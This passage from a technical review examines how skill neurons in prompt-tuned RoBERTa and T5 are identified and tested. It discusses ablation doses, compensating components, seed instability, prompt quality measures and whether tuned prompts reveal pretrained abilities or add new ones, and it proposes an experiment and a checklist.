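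Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, express this as a formula. They pair a true statement with a false one that differs only in the claimed fact. For the statement in question, m is the average of a neuron's two activations, and Δ is the partner's activation minus its own. Setting the neuron to a value v then gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it halfway between its values for the two statements, so it no longer distinguishes them, and a dose of −1 gives it its value for the other statement. If a neuron's activation is 0.9 for the true statement and 0.5 for the false one, the midpoint m is 0.7. For the true statement, Δ is −0.4, so setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −3.5, well past its value for the false statement. For the false statement, setting it to zero gives a dose of +3.5.

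In this example, setting the activations to zero removes the difference in activation between true and false statements, but it also pushes the model towards answering "false", because low activations go with false statements. Accuracy could fall to 50% simply because the model starts answering "false" every time.

Setting a neuron to zero removes its average contribution, which is a reason to be cautious about Ackermann and Ohmer's suppression results. The noise that Wang and colleagues added has different weaknesses, but it doesn't remove that average. Skill neurons in RoBERTa mattered more than random ones under both interventions, so losing the average can't fully explain the RoBERTa results. For T5, the only evidence comes from setting neurons to zero.

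A cleaner test would be to replace the skill-neuron activations for a favourable review with those from an unfavourable one and check whether the model switches to "Negative". As a control, the replacement activations could come from another favourable review. None of the skill-neuron studies reports this test.

### Other parts of the model can compensate

An ablation can also make a neuron look less important than it is. When researchers disable one component, others often change in ways that partly compensate, an effect known as self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues argue that these other components already counteract the first one in the intact model, so the ablation removes what they were counteracting rather than causing the model to recruit them.

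Their evidence comes from a true-or-false task in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the model's preference for the correct verdict. The researchers gave these core neurons different doses and measured how much later components contributed to the verdict. For doses between −1 and 1, the contribution E of a component was close to a straight line:

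E(λ) = E₀ + γλ

Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 had a negative slope, and the paper calls them counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at doses in between fairly well.

Suppose a counterweight has E₀ = 1 and γ = −2. In the intact model, where λ = 1, it contributes −1 and opposes the correct answer. At a dose of λ = 0, it contributes +1. If losing the core neuron's signal would otherwise reduce the preference for the correct answer by 6, the counterweight's change from −1 to +1 offsets 2 of that, and the researcher measures a drop of 4.

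If RoBERTa's skill neurons have counterweights, Wang and colleagues' accuracy curves understate how much the model relied on them. This would make comparisons between individual neurons less reliable, but it wouldn't undermine the finding that skill neurons matter more than random ones. The evidence for the straight-line rule comes mainly from one task with a one-word answer, and Ahmad and colleagues leave open how far the rule extends to other tasks, especially text generation.

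### More than one set of neurons can be enough

Even a sound ablation doesn't show that the chosen neurons are the only ones that could have produced the effect. Yavuz studied this with two-step questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, where the intermediate step is Simba and the answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. This made three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters prefer the intermediate name in 28 of 32 cases, while doing the same with random neurons never did.

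A group of 12 neurons has 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough to change the preferred answer in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two non-overlapping subsets could each change the answer. This happened more often when the model's initial confidence was low, although Yavuz chose the confidence threshold after seeing some of the data.

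Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, found a similar problem with neurons that predict whether a model's answer is wrong. They used a sparse probe, which gives most neurons a weight of zero, to select a handful of the 348,160 neurons in Gemma 3 4B. Setting nine of them to zero reduced accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%. Setting random neurons from the same layers to zero reduced it to 48.2%, so only about one point of the drop was specific to the selected neurons. The significance test compared zeroing the selected neurons with no intervention, not with zeroing random neurons.

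The selection was also unstable. Of 22 neurons selected across three datasets, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the probe had left out. When the researchers resampled the training data, pairs of runs shared on average 45% to 69% of the neurons that either run had selected.

Near-duplicate neurons should affect skill-neuron rankings differently from sparse probes. A sparse probe tends to keep one neuron from a group of near-duplicates and drop the rest somewhat arbitrarily. Predictivity is computed for each neuron separately, so near-duplicates of a highly ranked neuron also rank high, and the top 2% may contain the same information many times over. One could check this in RoBERTa by adding noise to every second skill neuron, then only to the others, then to all of them. If accuracy drops only when both halves are noisy, either half is enough for the task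 on its own.

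## How the quality of the tuned prompt affects the neuron scores

Changing the prompt changes the vectors that reach RoBERTa's neurons, even though the model's weights stay the same. A neuron can therefore score well under one prompt and badly under another. Zhao and colleagues list dependence on the quality of prompt tuning as a limitation of their method. They describe their experiments without giving the prompts' accuracy or comparing seeds, so it is hard to judge how much this affects their results.

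### Measuring the quality of a prompt

An accuracy of 75% is good on a hard task and poor on an easy one, so it helps to compare a prompt with the best the same model can do. Let A be the accuracy with the prompt on held-out examples, A₀ the accuracy from guessing and A* the best known accuracy of that model. A simple measure of quality, which doesn't come from the skill-neuron studies, is

q = (A − A₀) / (A* − A₀)

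A prompt that does no better than guessing has a q of 0, and one that matches the model's best has a q of 1. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned all of RoBERTa-base's weights on 12 tasks, 10 or 20 times each, and their results in *Revisiting Parameter-Efficient Tuning* provide values of A* for that model. In the table, the prompts for the first three tasks come from Wang and colleagues, and those for RTE, a small inference dataset, come from Ackermann and Ohmer.

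| Task | Guessing | Soft prompt | Full fine-tuning | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50.0 | 91.8 | 94.2 | 0.95 |
| QNLI | 50.0 | 85.7 | 92.4 | 0.84 |
| MNLI | 33.3 | 76.8 | 87.4 | 0.80 |
| RTE | 50.0 | 55–60 | 73.8 | 0.21–0.42 |

Better prompts could probably close much of the gap with fine-tuning on QNLI and MNLI, though fine-tuning may still reach accuracies that no prompt can. Ackermann and Ohmer got 90.4% on QNLI from the same model with an ordinary soft prompt. Chen and colleagues got 86.3% on MNLI with the pretrained weights frozen, although they trained a classifier as well as a prefix in every layer. The prompts behind the original skill-neuron results were therefore decent, but not the best possible on inference tasks.

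An accuracy above A* is also a warning sign. Ackermann and Ohmer report 98.7% on SST-2 for RoBERTa-base, 4.5 points above full fine-tuning, with a standard deviation of 2.6 over five prompts. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, these figures imply that one prompt scored about 94% and the other four almost 100%. Ackermann and Ohmer trained four of the prompts and took the fifth from Su and colleagues. The test reviews may have overlapped with the training data for the four new prompts, or the reported figures may contain a misprint.

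Prompts tuned from different random seeds may reach the same high accuracy in different ways, so researchers need to compare their neuron rankings. A prompt with high accuracy may also rely on a shortcut, which researchers can detect only on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

### Random, hand-written and tuned prompts

Wang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that tuning matters. They repeated their search in RoBERTa-base with two kinds of untuned prompt, random vectors and hand-written text. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the best neuron, or of the best two combined for the three-class tasks, MNLI and Tweet. The last column gives the random vectors' gain over chance as a share of the tuned prompt's gain.

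| Task | Random vectors | Hand-written | Tuned | Share without tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.8 | 98% |
| AG News | 96.0 | 95.9 | 98.9 | 94% |
| SST-2 | 78.1 | 83.3 | 91.6 | 68% |
| IMDB | 76.7 | 75.1 | 92.0 | 64% |
| QNLI | 69.5 | 65.2 | 86.0 | 54% |
| MNLI | 39.8 | 40.5 | 74.7 | 16% |
| Tweet | 48.2 | 48.6 | 56.0 | 0% |

For Tweet, "chance" means always giving the most common answer, which appears to score 48.3%.

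Random vectors are almost enough for the two topic tasks but nearly useless for MNLI. A likely reason is that individual words reveal more about an article's topic than about how two sentences are related. An article containing "striker" is probably about sport, and one containing "shareholders" is probably about business. A random prompt vector attends to the text arbitrarily, but it will usually pick up a few such words. In MNLI, the label depends on comparing two sentences, which can contain the same words but differ in meaning, as in "the judge followed the lawyer" and "the lawyer followed the judge". Training rewards prompts that bring the result of that comparison to the prompt positions, which a random vector would do only by chance.

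The gains from tuning do not divide neatly between inference and other tasks. QNLI is an inference task, but its gain is 16.5 points, close to IMDB's 15.3 and far below MNLI's 34.9. In QNLI, a passage that shares words with the question may be more likely to contain the answer, which would help random vectors. The comparison with MNLI is rough because its scores come from two neurons instead of one.

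A sensible hand-written prompt is not a reliable substitute for a tuned one. The hand-written prompts scored 5 points higher than random vectors on SST-2 but 4 points lower on QNLI. A hand-written prompt probably has far fewer than 127 tokens, so each neuron has fewer positions at which to score well. Different wording might also have scored higher.

These figures don't show which neurons achieved the scores. On AG News, the top score after tuning could be the same whether the best neuron under random vectors stayed in first place or dropped to 500th. The paper gives no correlation between the neuron rankings from untuned and tuned prompts.

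### An undertrained prompt hides neurons that matter

With a tuned prompt, two RoBERTa neurons are enough to reach 74.7% accuracy on MNLI. Someone who searched with random vectors instead would conclude that the model has almost no neurons for this task.

Ackermann and Ohmer ran into a milder version of this problem with RTE. They had planned to include the task but dropped it because accuracy after prompt tuning was only 55 to 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Chen and colleagues had similar trouble with trained prefixes, which averaged 57.4% on RTE with a standard deviation of 8.0 over 20 runs. Full fine-tuning of the same model, RoBERTa-base, averaged 73.8%, so the model can learn the task to some extent. A neuron search with the failed prompts could therefore have missed neurons that a better prompt would reveal.

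Suppose a neuron that detects contradictions scores 85% under a good prompt but 56% under a weak one. With 200 development examples, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The model has so many neurons that many useless ones would score above 56% by luck, so the contradiction neuron would be hard to identify under the weak prompt.

Dropping RTE was sensible, but if researchers leave out tasks on which prompt tuning fails, the published results will make skill neurons look more universal than they are known to be.

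A model can also fail because it doesn't give its answer in the required form. Lester and colleagues found that several mid-sized T5 models never learned to output a valid label on many tasks and scored 0%. These models had learned in pretraining to fill gaps in text, and they tended to copy part of the input or output nothing. An accuracy of 0% doesn't show that the model has no information about the answer, and some of its neurons might still predict the label. Comparing only the probabilities of the valid labels can separate a failure to produce the right format from a lack of information about the answer.

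Zhao and colleagues' arithmetic experiment is vulnerable in another way, because it uses the model's own loss as its metric. A weak prompt changes both the activations and the losses that the researcher correlates with them. For example, if the prompt hasn't taught the model to give only the chosen number, the loss may mostly reflect how unexpected that format is. The neurons with the highest correlations could then track the format or length of the answer.

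### A prompt that learned a shortcut finds neurons for the shortcut

On an inference task, a prompt can score well by making the model rely on lexical overlap, the shortcut that HANS tests for. Suppose this shortcut gives the right label for 800 of 1,000 development pairs. Suppose also that, under this prompt, one neuron tracks overlap and another imperfectly tracks the actual inference.

| | 800 pairs where the shortcut works | 200 pairs where it fails | All pairs |
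|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap neuron | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Inference neuron | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The overlap neuron ranks higher on the full set, and the problem shows up only on the 200 difficult pairs. When scoring those pairs, the researcher also has to use the direction of each neuron's predictions found on the ordinary data. Predictivity also counts reversed predictions, so the overlap neuron's 0% on the 200 pairs would otherwise become 100%.

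The last-digit shortcut in Zhao's multiplication problems may be a real case, although nobody has tested whether the model uses it. Lester and colleagues give a different example from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, about 20% of which are on nature or science. The vocabulary words closest to the tuned vectors often included "science", "technology" and "engineering". They suggest that the prompt may partly serve to prepare the model for a subject area. A neuron that responds to scientific text might be active under this prompt for reasons unrelated to answering yes or no.

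Testing a prompt on a different dataset for the same task can expose such habits. Lester and colleagues trained T5 on QQP, a set of question pairs from a website, and tested it on MRPC, a set of sentence pairs from the news. Prompt tuning scored 76.3% and full fine-tuning 73.1%. In a similar test of question answering, prompt tuning did better on four of six new datasets, with the largest gain on textbook questions (an F1 score of 66.8 against 54.3). Lester and colleagues attribute these results to the frozen weights, which leave less room to memorise quirks of the training data. Prompt tuning may therefore be less prone to shortcuts than fine-tuning, but a tuned prompt can still exploit regularities in its training data, as the control runs on factual prompts showed.

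### Different seeds can give different rankings

Ackermann and Ohmer's five prompts for RoBERTa-base on MRPC had an average accuracy of 74.8% with a standard deviation of 5.9. For T5-base, the figures were 77.5% and 2.6. The paper doesn't list the individual runs, but accuracies of 68, 69, 78, 79 and 80%, for example, would give RoBERTa's average and nearly the same standard deviation. A model can score in the high sixties on MRPC without any skill, so in that case two of the five prompts would have taught RoBERTa almost nothing.

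Averaging over both good and bad prompts affects the ranking of neurons. Suppose neuron E scores 80% under three good prompts and 68% under two bad ones, while neuron F scores 76% under all five. Averaged over all five prompts, F ranks first with 76% to E's 75.2%. If the researcher leaves out the bad prompts, E ranks first with 80%. Both choices are defensible, but the researcher should set the minimum accuracy for a prompt before looking at any neurons. Otherwise, they could too easily choose the prompts that give the ranking they prefer.

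Prompts with similar accuracies don't all make the same mistakes. Lester and colleagues tuned five prompts per task for T5-XXL and combined their answers by voting. This scored 91.3 on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks, compared with 90.5 for the average prompt and 91.0 for the best one. Voting can only improve on the average if the prompts disagree on some examples. The small gain suggests that they agree on most examples, but prompts that give the same answers may still produce different neuron scores.

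The evidence on how stable neuron scores are across prompts is incomplete. On SST-2, Wang and colleagues' best neuron has a predictivity of 91.6% with a standard deviation of 0.3 over five prompts. If this is the neuron with the highest average over the five, as their definition suggests, it predicted the label almost equally well under every prompt, which would be good evidence that the top neuron is stable. The scores vary more on MNLI and Tweet. The paper gives no rank correlation between seeds, and the closest figure is the correlation of 0.87 across random label words.

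Even a much higher correlation can hide a complete change at the top. The top 2% of RoBERTa-base's 36,864 neurons is 737 neurons. Suppose a second ranking swaps these with the 737 neurons just below them and keeps everything else in place. Spearman's correlation is

1 − 6 Σd² / (n³ − n)

where d is the change in a neuron's rank and n is the number of neurons. Here 1,474 neurons move by 737 places each, and the correlation is still 0.9999. The two lists of skill neurons have no neuron in common.

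*On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found a similar effect with natural-language prompts. It ranked prompts for three model families and repeated the ranking with five seeds. The rank correlations were fairly high, but the top prompt often changed between seeds.

Some disagreement between seeds would occur even with identical prompts, because every ranking comes from a limited sample of examples. *SelectInfer* (2026), which does not use soft prompts, shows how large this effect can be. It splits each dataset into ten chunks and lists the most active 40% of neurons for each chunk. The average overlap between chunks of the same dataset was between 58.6% and 69.5%, compared with about 24–26% between tasks. These figures concern activity rather than predictivity, and each chunk had only ten inputs. If overlap means shared neurons divided by all neurons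 on either list, two random lists of 40% would overlap by 25%, about the same as the overlap between tasks.

Switching to another kind of neuron score doesn't remove the dependence on the prompt. *Neuron Empirical Gradient* reports that its gradient score also varies across prompts, which limits the score's use for modifying particular language skills.

### What makes tuning succeed or fail

In 2021, Lester and colleagues varied the settings of prompt tuning one at a time in five sizes of T5, with three runs each. Most of the models needed more than one prompt vector to perform well but gained little beyond 20. Small models did best when the prompt started from the embeddings of the label words and worst when it started from random numbers. These choices mattered much less for T5-XXL, which did well even with a single vector.

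The skill-neuron studies used small models and random starting vectors, the conditions under which Lester and colleagues found prompt tuning most sensitive. Chen and colleagues considered ordinary prompt tuning too weak for models the size of RoBERTa-base and tested prefixes in every layer instead, so their figures on instability are only indirect evidence about soft prompts. Wang and colleagues' ordinary soft prompts still did well on SST-2, perhaps helped by a training set of almost 54,000 sentences.

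Better starting vectors can make the results more stable. *Learning a Better Initialization for Soft Prompts via Meta-Learning* (Huang, Qian and Yu, 2022) first trained a prompt on ten groups of texts so that it would adapt quickly to new sentiment tasks, then tuned it for T5-base on 40 examples per task. On laptop reviews, average accuracy was 70.9%, compared with 56.4% for an earlier way of pretraining prompts, and the standard deviation over five seeds was 2.0 rather than 4.1. *VIPAMIN* (2025) also reports lower variance with its initialization for image models, over ten runs that differed only in the order of the training data.

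Prompts that start from the same vectors may find the same neurons because they never moved far apart, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between prompts with independent random starts. Lester and colleagues found that when prompt vectors start from label words, those words often remain among the closest vocabulary words after training. A neuron's activation at those positions could therefore depend partly on how the text relates to the label word.

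#### Data, training steps and random seeds

Chen and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the starting weights and the data order using COPA, a test of cause and effect. For prefixes, the standard deviation of accuracy was 5.1 points when only the starting weights varied, 5.0 when only the data order varied, and 5.1 when both did. But average accuracy was only about 55%, and they tested on COPA's development set, which has 100 questions. Random guessing on that set would also give a standard deviation of 5 points, so the prefix results can't be used to separate the two effects. LoRA gives better evidence, with standard deviations of 7.9 and 8.6 points at accuracies of about 64%.

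Their results on training length are more useful. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, they compared training sets of 1,000 and 2,000 examples. After the same number of training steps, the spread between runs was about the same for both sizes. It rose at first and then fell, and the rise lasted longer for prefixes than for the other methods. Small datasets may therefore look unstable partly because a fixed number of passes through them amounts to fewer steps. Longer training doesn't always improve accuracy, though, and the best version of a prompt may come while the spread is still large.

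Using the same examples for several purposes can also make a prompt look better than it is. Chen and colleagues split RTE's development set in half. When they chose the stopping point on one half and tested on the other, prefixes scored 57.8%, compared with 67.2% when they used the same half for both. Wang and colleagues used development-set accuracy to decide when to stop training, then scored neurons on the same set. This probably matters little for SST-2, with its 13,470 examples, but it could noticeably inflate the neuron scores on a dataset as small as RTE.

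#### Recent work on stability

*A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (2025) lists sensitivity to the learning rate, inconsistent results from different starting vectors and weaker performance in small models among current challenges. The learning rate was 0.3 in Lester and colleagues' work, 0.003 in Zhao's and 0.001 in Wang's, but the first used a different training algorithm, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

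*Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) tunes prompts to make models rate text as particular human annotators do. Larger models again appear to help, since the standard deviation over three seeds never exceeded 0.015 for Qwen 3.5 9B but reached 0.09 for Llama 3.2 1B. Starting the prompt from text generally worked better for Llama, while starting from random vectors worked slightly better for Qwen.

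Size doesn't guarantee stability, however. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) trains a vision-language model on ten examples per task and compares soft prompts with LoRA over three seeds. LoRA's standard deviation across seeds was 7.9 times smaller on average. The paper attributes this to the prompt's few thousand parameters, which it says settle into different local optima (solutions that no small change improves).

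This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, who found that fewer trainable parameters made each method more stable. But they compared prefixes of different lengths and, separately, LoRA corrections of different sizes, whereas the 2026 comparison is between two methods that differ in much more than parameter count. The 2026 result therefore doesn't show that a longer soft prompt would be more stable. Also, three seeds give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation.

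*PTP* (2023) suggests another explanation for the instability. Its plots of the loss around a tuned prompt have sharp peaks, so a small change to the vectors can greatly reduce accuracy. To address this, the paper adds small perturbations during training, which favours prompts that still work when their vectors change slightly. It is unknown whether such prompts also give more consistent neuron rankings.

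### An experiment still to be done

As of October 2026, no published study seems to have varied the quality of a tuned prompt in steps and compared the resulting neuron rankings. The closest work uses prompts written in words. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) looks for attention heads that models use for tasks such as naming a country's capital. Some of the same heads were active whether the prompt gave instructions or examples, and the paper links differences between prompts to how strongly they activate these shared heads.

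Soft prompts might behave the same way. A weak prompt could activate the right neurons faintly, and tuning would then raise their scores without changing their ranking much. Alternatively, tuning could change which neurons rank highest.

One could test how prompt quality affects the neuron scores by tuning prompts for RoBERTa-base on AG News, SST-2 and MNLI from ten seeds and saving each prompt at several points during training, for example when MNLI accuracy first reaches 45, 55, 65 and 75%. The researcher would score all the neurons at each point and compare the ranking with those from the finished prompts of the other nine seeds. Comparing it with the finished prompt from the same seed would exaggerate the agreement, because both prompts come from the same training run. Agreement among the ten finished prompts would show the highest agreement one could expect.

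Weak prompts give low scores, so luck has more influence on their rankings. Low agreement with a finished prompt could be due to this noise alone. A standard correction divides the observed correlation by the reliability of the two rankings:

r_corrected = r_observed / √(r₁r₂)

The reliabilities r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of each ranking with a repeat of itself on new examples. Suppose r₁ is 0.5 for a weak prompt's ranking, r₂ is 0.9 for a finished prompt's ranking, and the observed correlation between the two rankings is 0.6. The corrected correlation is then 0.6/√(0.5 × 0.9), or about 0.89, so most of the apparent disagreement would be noise.

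The researcher should also run a reliance test on each weak prompt's ranking by putting the finished prompt back, adding noise to the neurons that the weak prompt ranked highest, and measuring the loss of accuracy. If accuracy fell as much as it does when noise is added to the finished prompt's own top neurons, a weak prompt would be good enough for finding neurons the model relies on. Producing weak prompts in other ways, such as with fewer vectors or training examples, would also be useful, since two prompts with 65% accuracy may be weak for different reasons.

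The cost should be manageable. Wang and colleagues spent about 1,000 GPU hours on all their experiments, using ordinary consumer graphics cards.

### A checklist for neuron studies with tuned prompts

Until someone runs that experiment, a study can include a few checks of its own:

- Report the prompt's accuracy next to the accuracy of guessing and the best known result for the same model. Include examples on which likely shortcuts fail, and score neurons on examples that played no part in deciding when to stop training.
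- Tune at least five prompts from independent random starts, list the accuracy of each, and decide in advance how accurate a prompt must be to count.
- Compare the neuron rankings from different seeds, using both a rank correlation and the overlap of the top neurons. Two random lists of 2% would have about 15 of RoBERTa-base's 737 top neurons in common.
- Repeat the search with random vectors in place of the tuned prompt, and report which neurons come out on top as well as their scores. If the same neurons lead with similar scores, tuning has added little to the search.
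- Tune another prompt on shuffled labels, then score the neurons under it with the correct labels. This prompt goes through the same training but has no real task to learn, so it shows how much of a neuron's score comes from training the vectors at all. It is a different check from shuffling the labels only when scoring neurons, which measures luck in selecting the best ones.

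## Whether tuning reveals an ability or adds one

Wang and colleagues used the label words "Positive" and "Negative" even for telling business news from sports news. Pretraining can't have taught RoBERTa which of these words stands for sport, so the tuned prompt must have supplied at least that link. The source of the rest of the skill is less clear. The prompt may only get the model to apply a distinction it learned in pretraining, in which case the skill neurons belong to the pretrained model. Or the prompt may do part of the classifying, in which case the neurons partly reflect the prompt.

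Tuning could plausibly add an ability. Training could adjust a prompt vector until its position picks out words such as "terrible" and "superb" and passes them to neurons that would otherwise have received a mixture of information from the whole review. The neurons' weights would stay the same, but the prompt would have learned to choose the words, which would make it similar to a probe with 97,536 parameters.

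### Random networks with random prompts

Wang and colleagues argue that skill neurons most likely come from pretraining. They compared RoBERTa-base with a network of the same design with random weights, and gave both networks random prompt vectors instead of tuned ones. The table shows the percent accuracy of the best neuron, or of the best two combined for MNLI and Tweet.

| Task | Random network | Pretrained RoBERTa |
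|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 52.8 | 78.1 |
| IMDB | 58.0 | 76.7 |
| QNLI | 54.3 | 69.5 |
| AG News | 62.7 | 96.0 |
| DBpedia | 60.9 | 98.8 |
| MNLI | 32.2 | 39.8 |
| Tweet | 48.3 | 48.2 |

On the five two-label tasks, the pretrained network leads by 15 to 38 points. Random vectors contain nothing about film reviews or news, so this lead must come from the pretrained weights. Objections to trained prompts do not apply here, because no prompt was trained.

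On Tweet, however, the pretrained network did no better than the random one, and on MNLI its lead was under 8 points. For these two tasks, the comparison provides little or no evidence that the skill existed before tuning. It doesn't show that the skill was missing either, since random vectors may fail to collect the right information from the text.

The comparison also can't show which part of pretraining matters, because resetting every weight randomizes the word embeddings as well as the layers. In a pretrained model, "awful" and "dreadful" probably have similar embeddings and affect a neuron in similar ways, while in a random network their embeddings are unrelated. This difference alone might explain much of the pretrained model's lead on topic classification. Keeping the pretrained embeddings and resetting only the layers would help separate the effect of the embeddings from that of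 the layers.

### The same neurons in models trained another way

The other argument for a pretraining origin is that the neurons found with prompts still matter when the model learns the task by a different method. Wang and colleagues tested this with adapter-based tuning and BitFit. Adapter-based tuning inserts small trainable layers between the frozen ones. An adapter typically shortens each vector, applies a non-linear function, expands the result and adds it to the original vector. BitFit trains only the constants that the model adds after its matrix multiplications, including b₁ and b₂ in the feed-forward formula. The 12 layers of RoBERTa-base contain about 101,000 such constants, close to the size of the soft prompt. Both methods leave K and V unchanged, so each neuron keeps the weights that define it.

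The researchers trained models with each method and then added noise to the neurons, following the predictivity ranking they had obtained with prompts. Accuracy fell faster than when they added noise to neurons in random order. Neurons found on tasks of the same type again mattered more than neurons found on other types of task. The importance of these neurons therefore doesn't depend on the particular prompt vectors used to find them.

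However, a neuron's behaviour can change even when its weights are fixed. BitFit can activate an inactive neuron by raising its bias in b₁, and an adapter can do so by changing the layer's input x, just as a prompt can. Either method could make a neuron contribute to a task for which the pretrained model had never used it.

The experiment supports the claim that pretraining gave these neurons weights that are useful for several kinds of training. It doesn't show that RoBERTa used them to judge sentiment before the task training. All three methods also learned from the same labelled data, which could explain why they settled on the same neurons. Repeating the procedure on a randomly initialized network would show how much agreement the shared data can produce on its own.

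### What trained prompts learned about facts

Wang and colleagues covered three of the four combinations of network and prompt, all but a tuned prompt on a random network. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) tested that combination on factual queries in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*. Each of their prompts covers one relation, such as place of birth, and was trained on 800 examples.

Such training could teach a prompt to guess some new facts, even though knowing that Dante was born in Florence doesn't tell anyone where John Donne was born. Simple methods that use no language model did surprisingly well on the test facts. Always giving the most common training answer for a relation was right for 17.3% of them. A naive Bayes classifier, which also uses the words in the subject's name, got 24.6%. The classifier got 62.0% on manufacturers, since a name like "Chevrolet Impala" contains the answer.

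Zhong and colleagues then reset all of BERT-base's weights to random values and tuned prompts for that network. On a test set they used to compare several models, these prompts got 19.9% of the facts right, compared with 50.8% for prompts tuned on the pretrained BERT-base. Almost all the correct answers from the random network were the most common ones. For example, it got 72.3% of the continents right by answering "Antarctica".

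The 31-point gap between 19.9 and 50.8 cannot all be credited to pretraining, because two results show that a prompt can learn more from its training data with a pretrained network than with a random one. AutoPrompt, an earlier method that searches for ordinary tokens, got 0% with the random network. With pretrained BERT, it found prompts that produced the most common answer over 95% of the time for six relations.

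The second result comes from a hybrid network with pretrained layers but random embeddings. For the relation "member of", a tuned prompt got 45.8% of the facts right in the hybrid and 2.2% in the fully random network. The hybrid's embeddings no longer held information about individual words from pretraining, so the prompt probably learned from the training data that names containing "football" go with FIFA. Pretrained layers apparently make such patterns easier for a prompt to learn. A low score on a fully random network is therefore weak evidence that the prompt learned little on the pretrained one.

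To get a better estimate, Zhong and colleagues divided the test facts into easy and hard ones. A fact was easy if any of three models could predict it from the training data: naive Bayes, a BERT network fine-tuned from fully random weights, or one fine-tuned with random embeddings. Compared with hand-written prompts, tuned prompts raised accuracy from 41.5% to 75.6% on the easy facts and from 24.3% to 33.0% on the hard ones. When these gains are weighted by group size, the easy facts account for roughly 64% of the improvement.

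The division is imperfect, because BERT may already have stored many of the easy facts and a prompt may exploit patterns that the three other models did not capture. Still, tuning seems to have added information about regularities in the training data, and it probably also brought out some facts that the hand-written prompts had failed to elicit.

Even choosing among ordinary sentences can have the first effect. For the relation "position held", an earlier method selected a prompt that differed from the hand-written one only by the word "a" before the blank. This word raised the share of "bishop" among BERT's answers from 9.5% to 50.9%, although only 27.3% of the correct answers were "bishop".

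For skill neurons, it is a minor concern that the prompt may have learned the most common answer, since a constant answer is right only half the time on a balanced two-label task. A bigger concern is that the prompt may have learned associations between words and labels. A prompt trained on 54,000 film sentences could easily have learned which words go with bad reviews.

### Coin flips and untrained networks

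Genewein and colleagues studied prompts in a setting simple enough to calculate the best possible predictions. They trained a one-layer transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one step at a time, to predict coin flips. Each training sequence had 100 flips of a single coin, whose probability of heads was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. After *h* heads in *n* flips, the best prediction for the next flip is

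P(heads) = (h + 1) / (n + 2)

They then froze the network and tuned a soft prefix of six vectors with 128 numbers each. Despite the name "prefix", this is ordinary soft prompting at the input. Tuning took 1,000 steps, each using 256 sequences of 50 flips, and they repeated it ten times. The first target was a coin that comes up heads 20% of the time. For comparison, they tried all 64 possible prefixes made of six real flips.

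The soft prefix made both networks predict this coin optimally, which none of the real sequences did. Real flips fall short because the formula gives a starting estimate of 2/8 = 0.25 after one head in six flips and 1/8 = 0.125 after no heads. A longer prefix of real flips would work better, because 20 heads in 100 flips gives 21/102, or about 0.206, and later flips would move the estimate less.

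#### Which tasks a prompt can reach

Their Bayesian account treats each possible coin as a task τ, to which the pretrained network assigns a probability P(τ). A prompt *s* updates this probability according to Bayes' rule:

P(τ | s) ∝ P(s | τ) · P(τ)

If pretraining gave a task zero probability, no prompt can raise that probability. A long enough prompt can concentrate the probability on a single task from pretraining, but it can't introduce a task that requires substantially new behaviour. This is a precise version of the view that prompts only reveal existing abilities.

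Prompt tuning can also fail when the target is a mixture of tasks. In the second target, the sequence came from one of two coins, chosen with equal probability, whose heads probabilities were 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose the first ten flips are five heads and five tails, and the eleventh is heads. Someone who knows about the two coins thinks the 0.8 coin is four times as likely as the other, and predicts heads on the next flip with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The pretrained network's formula gives only 7/13, or 0.54. Adding three heads and three tails as a prompt makes the prediction even less responsive to the eleventh flip, lowering it to 10/19, or 0.53.

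No soft prefix reached the optimum on this target either, even with 25 vectors, whereas fine-tuning all the weights did. The limit predicted by the theory therefore held here for soft prompts, although the theory covers only prompts made of ordinary tokens. Soft vectors can put the network into internal states that no sequence of flips would produce.

#### Prompts without pretraining

Genewein and colleagues tuned soft prefixes for networks with random weights, which had learned no tasks for a prompt to select. The transformer still came close to the best possible predictions, both for coins of any bias and for the pair of coins, which the Bayesian account does not explain. The transformer's predictions got worse quickly after the 50 flips used in tuning. In the untrained LSTM, a prefix had very little effect.

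The transformer's architecture may account for much of the ability. If an attention head gives every earlier flip equal weight, its output already contains the proportion of heads. Adding a prompt mixes in a fixed vector, whose share of the attention shrinks as flips accumulate. If the prompt gets as much attention as two flips and its value is halfway between heads and tails, the output after h heads in n flips is (h + 1)/(n + 2), the optimal formula. This example is idealised, and the network still has to turn that output into a probability, but it shows how a prompt could complete a method that random weights had nearly provided.

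Tasks that require knowledge of words are much harder to solve this way. Prompts tuned for the random BERT rarely did better than always giving the most common answer, and trained prefixes in a random GPT-2 did no better. The coin results show that a soft prompt can add part of a solution, but not how much it adds in RoBERTa.

### Control tasks and their limits

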